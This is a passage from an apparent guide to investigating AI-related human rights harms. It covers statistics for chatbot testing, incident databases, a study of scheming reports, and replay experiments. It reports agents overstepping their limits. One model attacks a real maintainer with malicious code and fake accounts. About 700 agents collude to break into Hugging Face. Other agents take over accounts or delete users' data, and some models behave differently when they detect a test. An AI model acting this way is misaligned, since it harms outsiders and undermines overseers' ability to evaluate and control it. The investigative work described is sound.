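Outcome data must cover more than the people flagged. Amnesty's toolkit therefore says testers need a comparison group, such as people chosen at random. In the example of the two districts, a monitor who saw only the flagged claims would find that half the flags were right in each district. She would miss the difference in false positive rates, because calculating those rates also requires counting the correct claims that the software did not flag, 640 in the north and 820 in the south.

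The data was seven years old when the reporters published, and the agency could easily have said that things had changed. It was still enough to bring in Sweden's data protection authority, which had more power than the reporters. The authority stepped in from June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

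For the 340 refused housing claims, the monitor should probably ask for outcome data first, starting with the totals for each district. She would also want a caseworker to recheck a random sample of both refused and approved claims, since refusals overturned on appeal cover only the people who appealed. The office may well say no, as Denmark's benefits authority did when Amnesty proposed a joint audit.

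### Human Rights Watch's analyses of software

An organisation can sometimes obtain the software without the deployer's help. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of a phone app that police in Xinjiang, China, used to report to a mass surveillance system. Cure53, a German security firm, reverse engineered the app for Human Rights Watch, taking a copy apart to work out how it operated. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's blood type, and to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. It also treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

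Human Rights Watch had no login for the app and no access to the central system. It could learn from the app what the authorities told police to look for, but not how the central system weighed the answers or how many people it picked out. It had to rely on interviews and official documents for evidence of what happened to people.

In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported on about 160 educational products that 49 governments had recommended for online learning during the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that 89% of them put children's privacy at risk or infringed it. Its researchers examined what the apps' code could do and, for some products, also watched what data left the device during use. The second test matters because an app may contain code for collecting a child's location but never run it. Human Rights Watch published its technical evidence so that companies could check the findings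 about their products and point out errors.

These precedents are useful for the welfare office's software but less so for a chatbot, because nobody can yet read the billions of learned numbers in a language model and find the ones that lead to patients being told to stop their medication. An investigator has to run the model and see what it produces.

### Testing chatbots and agents

Because a model's replies vary from one run to the next, a failure rate from a small test is only a rough estimate. If 5 of 50 replies are dangerous, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate for that prompt could reasonably be from about 3% to 22%. If a second chatbot produces 9 dangerous replies in 50, the monitor can't yet claim that it is more dangerous, because the difference could easily be due to chance. She should publish the number of runs along with the percentage. It also helps to have a doctor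 grade the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

A test with no failures also leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 harmless replies in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure make a rate above 1% unlikely, but they are almost no evidence against rates well below that. If the chatbot fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 300 will miss the problem 99.7% of the time. With 10 million such conversations a day, it would still fail about 100 people a day. The monitor would need roughly 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

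Real failures can be that rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The search found three, or about one in 47,000, in which a model had got into outside systems without permission. The company later found a fourth in a set that the first search had missed, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. An outside group running a few hundred tests would almost certainly have found nothing, but any of the organisations broken into might have noticed and complained.

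These calculations also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. Three hundred runs of one polite question are weak evidence of what happens after six weeks of late-night conversation, and the brother's transcript was 212 pages long. His custom instructions and the chatbot's memory may also have shaped its replies, so a test from a new account could give a different result even on the same model. With his consent, the monitor could test from his account, but each test conversation might add to the memory she is studying. It is safer to copy his settings and earlier messages into a separate account and record what she could not copy.

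Companies also change models without announcing it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and its accuracy fell from 98% in March to 2% in June. The model had changed, but the fall in accuracy was partly an artefact of the test, because every number in the first version was prime. Other researchers pointed out that the model had switched from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no.

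If a monitor asks only about medicines that are dangerous to stop, a chatbot that always says "keep taking it" will get a perfect score, although that advice could kill someone having an allergic reaction. She should also include questions where the right answer is to stop. She should repeat a fixed set of questions on each day of testing, because a sudden change in the answers may mean that the company has replaced the model.

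Finally, some models can detect that they are being tested, which can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual when a prompt looks like a check on its conduct, and may take less care with the people in a scenario when they seem invented. The monitor can reduce the problem by writing prompts that look like ordinary messages, including spelling mistakes.

### The AI Security Institute's replay

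An investigator who has a full record of an incident can do something closer to a controlled experiment. She can restart the system from a saved point, change one thing and see whether it still acts the same way. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a replay of this kind for an incident that its own testing had caused.

In July AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent instead acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did this in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project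 and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a "persona" invented for the exercise. If that belief explained the attack, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding than disregard for other people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it did.

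A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person. A second program without internet access simulated the responses to the model's commands, so the model's actions could not affect anyone.

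The added information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

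This is good evidence that a simple lack of information did not cause the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues go further and suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue with the task. They listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered plainly invalid. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that he was not real. This part of the case is weaker, as they acknowledge, because it relies on the models' reasoning and answers and they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

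The replay covered one event, so the researchers built 100 other simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was more general. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Little: it raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs |
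| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It often ran out of room for text, so longer runs might have given a higher rate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that the results of its commands were made up |
| Opus 5 | 1% | It was much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of its conduct |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | The same |
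| Opus 5.5 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer here, but they also recognised the test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. The zeros are also uncertain because the number of runs was limited. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies nearly 300 runs or more, and if the researchers ran Opus 5.5 about as often, its true rate in these scenarios could still be close to 1%.

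These percentages don't measure how often the models would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post (Willison (2026)) that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, quotes the institute's admission that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Mistakes in the setup had sometimes led agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But in some runs an agent attacked outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the task legitimately.

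AISI was also investigating itself. Anthropic published a separate analysis, but AISI and Anthropic worked closely together and shared their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigators. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, the evaluator that studied the attack by OpenAI's agents, for an independent review.

A human rights group would not have AISI's access to the models' full reasoning or to versions without safeguards, but it could copy the basic design. If the brother agreed, the monitor could take his conversation up to the message before the harmful advice and run it 50 times unchanged, 50 times without his diagnosis, and 50 times without his custom instructions. If the advice appeared in 20 of the first 50 runs and none of the last 50, the custom instructions would be the most likely trigger, and she would need to find out who wrote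 them and why. She should run these tests soon after receiving the transcript, because outsiders can't run them once the company withdraws the model.

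## Counting incidents from public posts

A monitor who can't test a system can still collect complaints about it. Suppose, after the sister comes forward, the monitor searches social media and finds 60 posts about chatbots telling people to stop their medication. Before publishing that number, she has to decide what it measures.

A report is one account of an event, and an incident is the event itself, so ten posts about the brother's case would be ten reports of one incident. A pattern is a set of separate incidents with something important in common, such as the same product giving the same bad advice in similar circumstances. Prevalence is the number of times a problem happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. If 60 conversations contain the advice, the prevalence is 10% when there were 600 conversations in total, and one in a million when there were 60 million.

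Once a monitor has authenticated public reports, the monitor can use them to show that incidents happened and, if the incidents are independent of each other, that there is a pattern. The reports can't be used to establish how common such incidents are, because hardly anyone posts about a conversation in which nothing went wrong.

Public reports are also weak evidence of a trend. The number of incidents in a collection depends on how much people use the system, how often it misbehaves per use, and what share of those cases somebody posts and the collector finds. If all three grew by a factor of 1.7, the count would grow by a factor of about 4.9 (1.7³), even though the system misbehaved only 1.7 times as often per use.

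### How incident databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors group reports under numbered incidents. Its home page shows an incident numbered 1,697 with a report numbered 7,977, so it probably holds nearly five reports per incident on average.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them, about a tenth, come from Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then searched older local press coverage for earlier cases. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The date an incident was added can also mislead, because some happened years earlier. One of the 148 is the failure of Google's phone alerts to warn people properly before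 an earthquake in Turkey in February 2023.

Most cases reach databases like this through the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that journalists favour stories that are new or emotional, or that involve a death, so the databases miss many technical failures. Only 11 of Atherton's 148 incidents fall under agents and cybersecurity. Eight fall under civil rights and decisions by public institutions, a group that also includes facial recognition and military targeting. A claimant who loses her housing benefit is unlikely to make the news unless a reporter is already investigating the welfare office. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project using language models to classify the database's reports, but classification can't add cases that nobody reported.

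The OECD's AI incidents monitor collects news articles through a commercial service and uses AI to label them. It lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A rising count could therefore mean only that journalists are writing more about AI.

The size of an entry also varies widely. The OECD counts *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* as one incident, although it covers nearly 700 cases from a single study. (The software labelled one news article about the same study a hazard, meaning that no harm had occurred yet.) The OECD also counts *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) as one incident, although it covers about 3 million images. The AI Incident Database assigns one incident number to Discord's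 wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users. By these conventions, the 340 refused housing claims would be one incident, so a monitor should also publish the number of people affected.

### The study of transcripts posted on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, tried to find cases of scheming that the news misses. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its users or developers want. With funding from AISI, they collected posts from X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

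A post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and contain either a term connected with scheming or an expression of alarm. The search used more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 basic terms such as "gaslight", "delete" and "without permission". The alarm terms included "yikes", "skynet" and a skull emoji.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
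| Posts that passed a quick screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Distinct incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers told the screening model to keep borderline posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming or something related to it was a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence could still be partial or the behaviour minor.

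"Something related" is broad enough to include a single action against the user's wishes, even if the system hid nothing. In one case, an agent whose operator had cut off its access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. In another, a model posed as a different company's model for seven hours. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that publicly shamed a programmer for rejecting its code, and none scored 9. Claude rated harm separately, so a post could count even if it involved no harm. Some of the 698 are therefore not AI incidents in the OECD's sense.

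The researchers found 112 posts about an agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, and counted them as one incident. But they counted five posts about Replit's coding agent as five incidents, although by the study's own descriptions two concern the same deleted database, two concern the same deleted codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several tools. The database deletion happened in July 2025, three months before the collection began, which shows that the study's dates are those of posts and may be months later than the events. These mistakes barely affect the total. The researchers describe their last check for duplicates as a manual review, but they list Claude as the tool for it.

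The study made headlines for the rise in incidents it counted, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many.

### How many of the 698 are genuine

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) had the lowest score that the study accepted, and the other 182 scored 6 or more. If Claude's scores were slightly too high, most of the incidents could fall below the study's cutoff.

Even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms when genuine cases are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts. That would be about 367 posts, or 41% of the 895.

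The researchers checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post and discussed any scores that differed by more than two points until they were closer. Nine models, including Claude, then scored the same posts three times each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude agreed with their combined score at 0.77, the highest of the nine models.

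This doesn't quite show that Claude is better than a human expert. The average of two experts' ratings is less noisy than either expert's ratings alone, so it is easier to match. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best on these same posts, so its score is probably a little inflated by luck.

The larger problem is that 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate of 0.2%. Ruling out that rate would take a test of about 1,500 irrelevant posts with no mistakes.

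Two people could check the count with less work by reading a random 200 of the 895 accepted posts. If they judged 120 to be genuine, the share of genuine posts among all 895 would probably be between 53% and 67%, and the study could include a corrected total.

To guard against fakes, Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude to reject jokes, memes, scams and advertising, to give a score of zero to any post without a transcript, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to choose the lower score when two were possible. These instructions should remove many worthless posts, but they are less useful against a careful forger, whose edited screenshot will look plausible. Several of the published examples also rely partly on an agent's own output describing what it did wrong. The researchers looked into the background of some cases and suggest contacting the people who posted when more certainty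 is needed. A human rights organisation should contact them every time, because it would be publishing an allegation.

They also compare their method with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines, to defend using reports that nobody has fully verified. This is a good defence of collecting the posts, because side-effect schemes can reveal reactions too rare to appear in a clinical trial, and researchers can likewise use unusual posts to decide what to test for. But medicines regulators don't treat the number of reports as a rate, and they can find out roughly how many people take a drug.

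They have also learned that publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. After the inactive ingredients in a common thyroid drug were changed in New Zealand in 2007, the regulator received more than a thousand reports of side effects in under two years, compared with 14 in the previous 30 years. The active ingredient had not changed, but news coverage had been heavy.

### Why the count rose

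False alarms cast more doubt on the total number of incidents than on the rise. If Claude wrongly passed 0.2% of screened posts throughout, about 62 of the first month's 65 incidents would be false alarms, compared with about 107 of the last month's 319. A constant error rate would therefore understate the real proportional increase. Errors could explain the rise only if the error rate grew, perhaps because an agent's mistakes look more like scheming than a chatbot's do.

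More talk about AI doesn't seem to explain the rise in incidents either. Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of about 1.3. The share of screened posts that were counted as incidents tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The researchers' statistical tests also make chance a very unlikely explanation.

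That leaves at least three explanations besides worse behaviour by the models. People may have used agents much more. Those with good evidence may have become more willing to share it, even if general discussion grew slowly. And the evidence may have improved, since a coding agent prints its commands on the screen, where users can easily photograph them. An incident that would have scored 4 with a blurry picture could score 5 with a clear one. The published table of scores starts at 5, so readers can't see how many posts scored just below that.

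Growing use is probably the strongest of these. Summify's *Can AI “Scheme”?*, an automated summary of a podcast episode by the computer scientist Cal Newport, reports that he attributes the rise mainly to OpenClaw, free software that let ordinary people build their own agents. He dates its public launch to January 25, 2026, although the study lists it under November 2025. He also blames Yue's viral post for a spike in late February. Her post can't have caused the spike directly, because the study counted all 112 posts about her emails as one incident, but it may have encouraged other people to post about their own incidents. The researchers could test Newport's explanation by removing every OpenClaw case and counting again.

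Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more use of agents or changes in reporting could account for the increase, and that estimating how prone a model is to scheming would require the total number of interactions, which only the companies have. If agents were no worse in March than in October but five times as many people used them, about five times as many would have lost files. A monitor could fairly write that more users were reporting harm, but not that the models had become more deceptive.

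Some critics object more to the word "scheming". Newport argues that language models only continue a text and don't plan, and Sify, a technology site, says that "No AI is scheming, cheating or lying." Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had already criticised laboratory research on scheming. They compared it with early attempts to teach apes language, which failed partly because researchers were biased and hadn't settled what would count as evidence. The CLTR study is clearer about what counts as evidence, since it publishes its scoring rules and full prompt. It also includes the caveat that ordinary incompetence might explain the most damaging cases. A monitor can avoid most of this argument by describing what the system did, such as deleting a user's photographs, because the user's loss is the same whatever the system was trying to do.

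CLTR continues to count incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's figure. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 306 in July, 158 in June and 1,664 so far in 2026.

If the method stayed the same, July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was no worse than the 10.0 a day that the original study found between February 9 and March 12. July was "almost double" June, but only because June was unusually low, at 5.3 a day. If the total of 1,664 covers January to July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, and July was about 28% above that average. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) lists all of July's cases as a single incident.

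The count also misses many cases. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026), and the observatory believes its figures are too low because it relies on people noticing a problem and posting about it on X. Patients and benefit claimants are probably much less likely than developers to do so. Companies also know of many cases that never become public. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly from companies' own publications, and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. So the observatory's total may include many cases that aren't genuine and still be far below the true number.

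### Sampling outputs: Grok's images

An investigator can estimate how common a harm is if she can take a random sample of everything a system produced, including the harmless outputs. This was possible with xAI's chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers didn't have to wait for complaints.

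The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

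The estimated totals are less exact than they look. Given the sample size, the first could plausibly be off by about 30,000 in either direction through chance. The second is based on only 101 images, so the real number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The estimate depends more on CCDH's definition of a sexualized image than on sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. An ordinary holiday picture in a swimsuit would qualify. CCDH also didn't look at the users' prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of people who don't exist. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that the report didn't say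 how many images lacked the consent of the person shown. The evidence therefore doesn't support the title of the OECD's entry, which calls millions of the images non-consensual.

CCDH used an AI tool to classify the images, and false alarms affect its two estimates very differently. If the tool wrongly labelled 0.2% of the harmless images as sexualised, that would add only about 14 to the 12,995. If it wrongly labelled 0.2% of the other images as sexualised images of children, those errors would make up about 40 of the 101. The second figure therefore needed human checking, and Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* reports that CCDH combined automated tools with manual review to confirm the cases involving under-18s.

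For the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. This share is lower than CCDH's 65% partly because it leaves out men and children and was meant to be conservative. The researcher Genevieve Oh studied a single day and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), compared with CCDH's average of about 11,400. The three methods differ enough that the numbers shouldn't match exactly, but all of them found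 very large numbers of sexualised images.

Sampling can also measure a trend without depending on how many people complain. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of about 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Between those dates, X limited image generation on the platform to paying users. The restrictions probably explain much of the fall, although some users may have stopped requesting such images once governments began investigating. Complaints might well have risen over the same period because of the publicity.

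X and xAI didn't respond when the New York Times asked for comment, and xAI's automated reply to AFP was "Legacy Media Lies". In mid-January, X announced further restrictions and said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Part of that promise can be checked against CCDH's sample, in which 29% of the sexualised images of children were still on X on January 15.

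All these estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly. Its app and website could still produce sexual images in private, where nobody outside the company could sample them. Researchers may also be unable to collect public posts if the platform objects. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexual images made without consent.

Conversations with a chatbot like the brother's are all private, so the nearest equivalent would be to choose users at random and ask for their data exports. If 2,000 people agreed and four of them had received the dangerous advice, the monitor could estimate that about one in 500 users had received it. People with the most sensitive conversations would be the most likely to refuse, so she would also have to publish how many people she had asked.

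## Field observers, affected people and investigators inside companies

A field observer sees events or their effects first-hand and records them for an investigation. She can notice things that nobody designed a system to record. A chatbot user's data export, for example, contains only what the company's software saved. It won't show that a pharmacist noticed he had stopped collecting his tablets, or that a neighbour heard him arguing with his phone at three in the morning.

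She can also change her plans. Human Rights Watch bases some researchers permanently in cities such as Bujumbura and Tashkent, and the others travel regularly to interview people and inspect sites. If a witness mentions a second burnt house, the researcher can go and look at it. The monitor with the spreadsheet of 340 refused claims has only the spreadsheet, so if it has no column for why a claimant missed a deadline, she won't find the reason.

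When the act happens on a server, as with the refused housing claims, a monitor can see little on the spot. She has to find people who saw the effects and people who can read the machine's records, and they are seldom the same people.

### Amnesty's case for testimony

In its toolkit for investigating algorithms, Amnesty International writes that interviews with affected people "must sit at the heart of any investigation". It gives several reasons, of varying strength.

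The most convincing argument for interviewing affected people is that a human rights violation happens to somebody. A log may show that a claimant scored 0.71 and was refused, but not that she then spent three weeks sleeping in her car. Amnesty argues that people's experiences are essential to fully understanding how a system affected their rights. This is a good reason to interview them, but it doesn't show that their testimony should outweigh other evidence about what the software did.

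Amnesty also points out that researchers can do interviews without access to the code or data. Together with news and UN reports, interviews can reveal serious harms even when the authorities refuse access, as they will to most small groups. However, a claimant rejected by a clerk would tell much the same story as one rejected by software, so interviews might establish a harm without showing that an AI system was involved.

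Amnesty is also concerned that purely technical research implies that a technical fix would be enough. Rotterdam could have removed gender and language from its model and still investigated about 1,000 welfare recipients a year, chosen more fairly. Some of those recipients might have said that the investigations themselves were the problem. This is a good reason to let affected people help choose the research questions, but it has little to do with which evidence is reliable.

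Finally, Amnesty argues that purely technical work weakens people's power to challenge a system. That matters to a campaigning organisation, but a finding's usefulness in a campaign is not evidence that it is true.

People often don't know that software decided their case, so the toolkit suggests asking them for copies of official letters, which may mention an automated system. But even a claimant who knows about the software can't tell from her own case whether it discriminates. A single mother in Rotterdam had no way of knowing that a man with an otherwise identical file would have received a lower score. She could describe how the investigation affected her, but someone with access to the model had to find the difference in scores.

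Other harms have no human witness. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare website in June 2026, nobody at the agency noticed, so there was nobody to interview about the break-in itself. Staff could describe only what happened after OpenAI emailed the agency three months later.

These objections limit Amnesty's argument but don't refute it. Testimony should be central when investigators establish what a harm was and how serious it was, and records when they establish what the system did. Amnesty would probably mostly agree, since in the same toolkit it calls access to information about the system "also paramount" and recommends pursuing both together where possible.

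### What the records left out in Serbia

Testimony can also correct a record that contains no obvious mistake. Serbia's Social Card Law took effect in March 2022. It created a registry that combines data about benefit claimants from several government databases and alerts social workers when a claimant's circumstances appear to have changed. The A11 Initiative, a Serbian human rights group, and others asked Amnesty International to help investigate the registry's effects.

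In a 2023 report, Amnesty described a Roma woman who lost her social assistance after a charity gave her money for her daughter's funeral and the system treated it as income. An investigator comparing the registry with the bank's records would have found that they matched, because the payment was real and the mistake was in how the system classified it.

A social worker explained why records could look accurate and still misdescribe Roma families. In a hypothetical case, a scrapyard pays only into bank accounts, and one man with an account sells scrap for four households. The registry shows him earning 40,000 dinars a month and the other three households earning nothing, although he keeps 10,000 and gives the rest to his neighbours. Every entry matches a receipt, and a more detailed log of receipts would not show how the money was shared.

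To find the mistake, someone has to ask how the families share the money. The man has a reason to understate his income, so the monitor should interview the other households separately and compare the amounts. The social worker is a particularly useful witness because she sees both the record and the family, but she may want to defend decisions that her office made.

### The people in a position to observe

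A monitor investigating an AI system can usually find more potential observers than she expects, but each sees only part of what happened.

| Observer | What they can see first-hand | Main weakness as a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | The letter or conversation, and what followed | They usually can't see how the system produced its output |
| Caseworkers | The software's outputs alongside many people's real circumstances | They may fear for their jobs, or blame the software for their own decisions |
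| Software maintainers | What an agent did to their project or servers | They may not know whose agent it was |
| Users who donate data | The outputs that their own accounts received | Volunteers may not be typical |
| Company staff | Logs, test results and internal warnings | They may be bound by confidentiality, loyal to the company or angry with it |

Caseworkers are probably the most neglected of these. A caseworker who handles 200 claims a year can notice a pattern that no claimant could, but she will remember the upsetting cases best. A monitor could make her a field observer by asking her to keep a dated note of every case in which the software's output seemed wrong, and to record the total number of cases she handled.

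Organisations that an agent attacks can be very good witnesses. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face analysed its own systems and found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could establish that the break-in had happened without OpenAI's help, but it could not tell from its logs what instructions the agents had received.

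Company staff often know the most and take the greatest risk by talking. If only six people attended a meeting, the company may identify a source from one sentence about it. Amnesty's toolkit puts the safety of sources and researchers ahead of revealing information, so a monitor may have to leave out her best evidence or find the same fact in a document that hundreds of employees could open.

### Closed countries and closed companies

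Human rights organisations already investigate countries that won't let them in, such as North Korea. Human Rights Watch contacts people inside by phone or online, mostly to get background and identify abuses. It checks who they are, compares their accounts with other sources, and only occasionally publishes testimony gathered this way. It also interviews people who have just crossed the border, often in refugee camps, and describes this as one of its most effective methods. To check reports of an attack on a village, it can buy satellite images from before and after.

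Each of these methods has a rough equivalent for monitoring a company. The monitor can talk to current employees over an encrypted app, find people who recently left, and test its product from outside on different dates.

Former employees of AI companies are harder to use as witnesses than refugees are. Thousands of people may flee a district, so a researcher can compare many accounts from people who don't know one another. Perhaps a dozen people worked on a safety test, they probably all know one another, and some may still own shares in the company. A refugee may have seen soldiers burn her house, whereas a former engineer may only have heard a colleague describe a log. But employees of AI companies rarely face prison or death for talking, and some can bring documents with them.

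Outside tests are also a poor substitute for satellite images. The government under investigation doesn't usually own the satellite, and image archives go back decades, which is how Human Rights Watch could date the wall at the Minab school. An AI company controls the product that the monitor is testing. It can close her account or replace the model, and she can't get an archived record of how the old one behaved. She therefore needs to start recording before she knows what she is looking for.

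Closed governments sometimes invite a delegation and control what it sees. Companies can do the same, and a monitor who accepts such an invitation has to judge how much the host's conditions limit what she can find.

### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing so far to a field mission inside an AI company followed the attack on Hugging Face. The incident arose in an evaluation, not in a product customers were using. OpenAI had assigned agents to break into test software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

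*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis was 91 pages long and appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account.

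OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from July 29 to July 31. It supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a reasonable way to study an attack, but it would tend to leave out agents that read the messages and did nothing. After the investigators raised questions about the data in a first draft, OpenAI invited them back for two days. After a second draft, it invited them for two more. On the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these had been supplied earlier, so the total was about 1,300.

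The extra time let Wijk and colleagues correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought a recurring word in the agents' messages meant a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

They also checked whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant material by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity between July 7 and July 13, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. An investigator in a prison could similarly choose names at random from the register and ask to see each prisoner.

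OpenAI kept a lot of control over the inquiry. It set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either. This was much less access than METR itself had proposed. The Decoder reports that METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data.

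### Falsified records and AI readers

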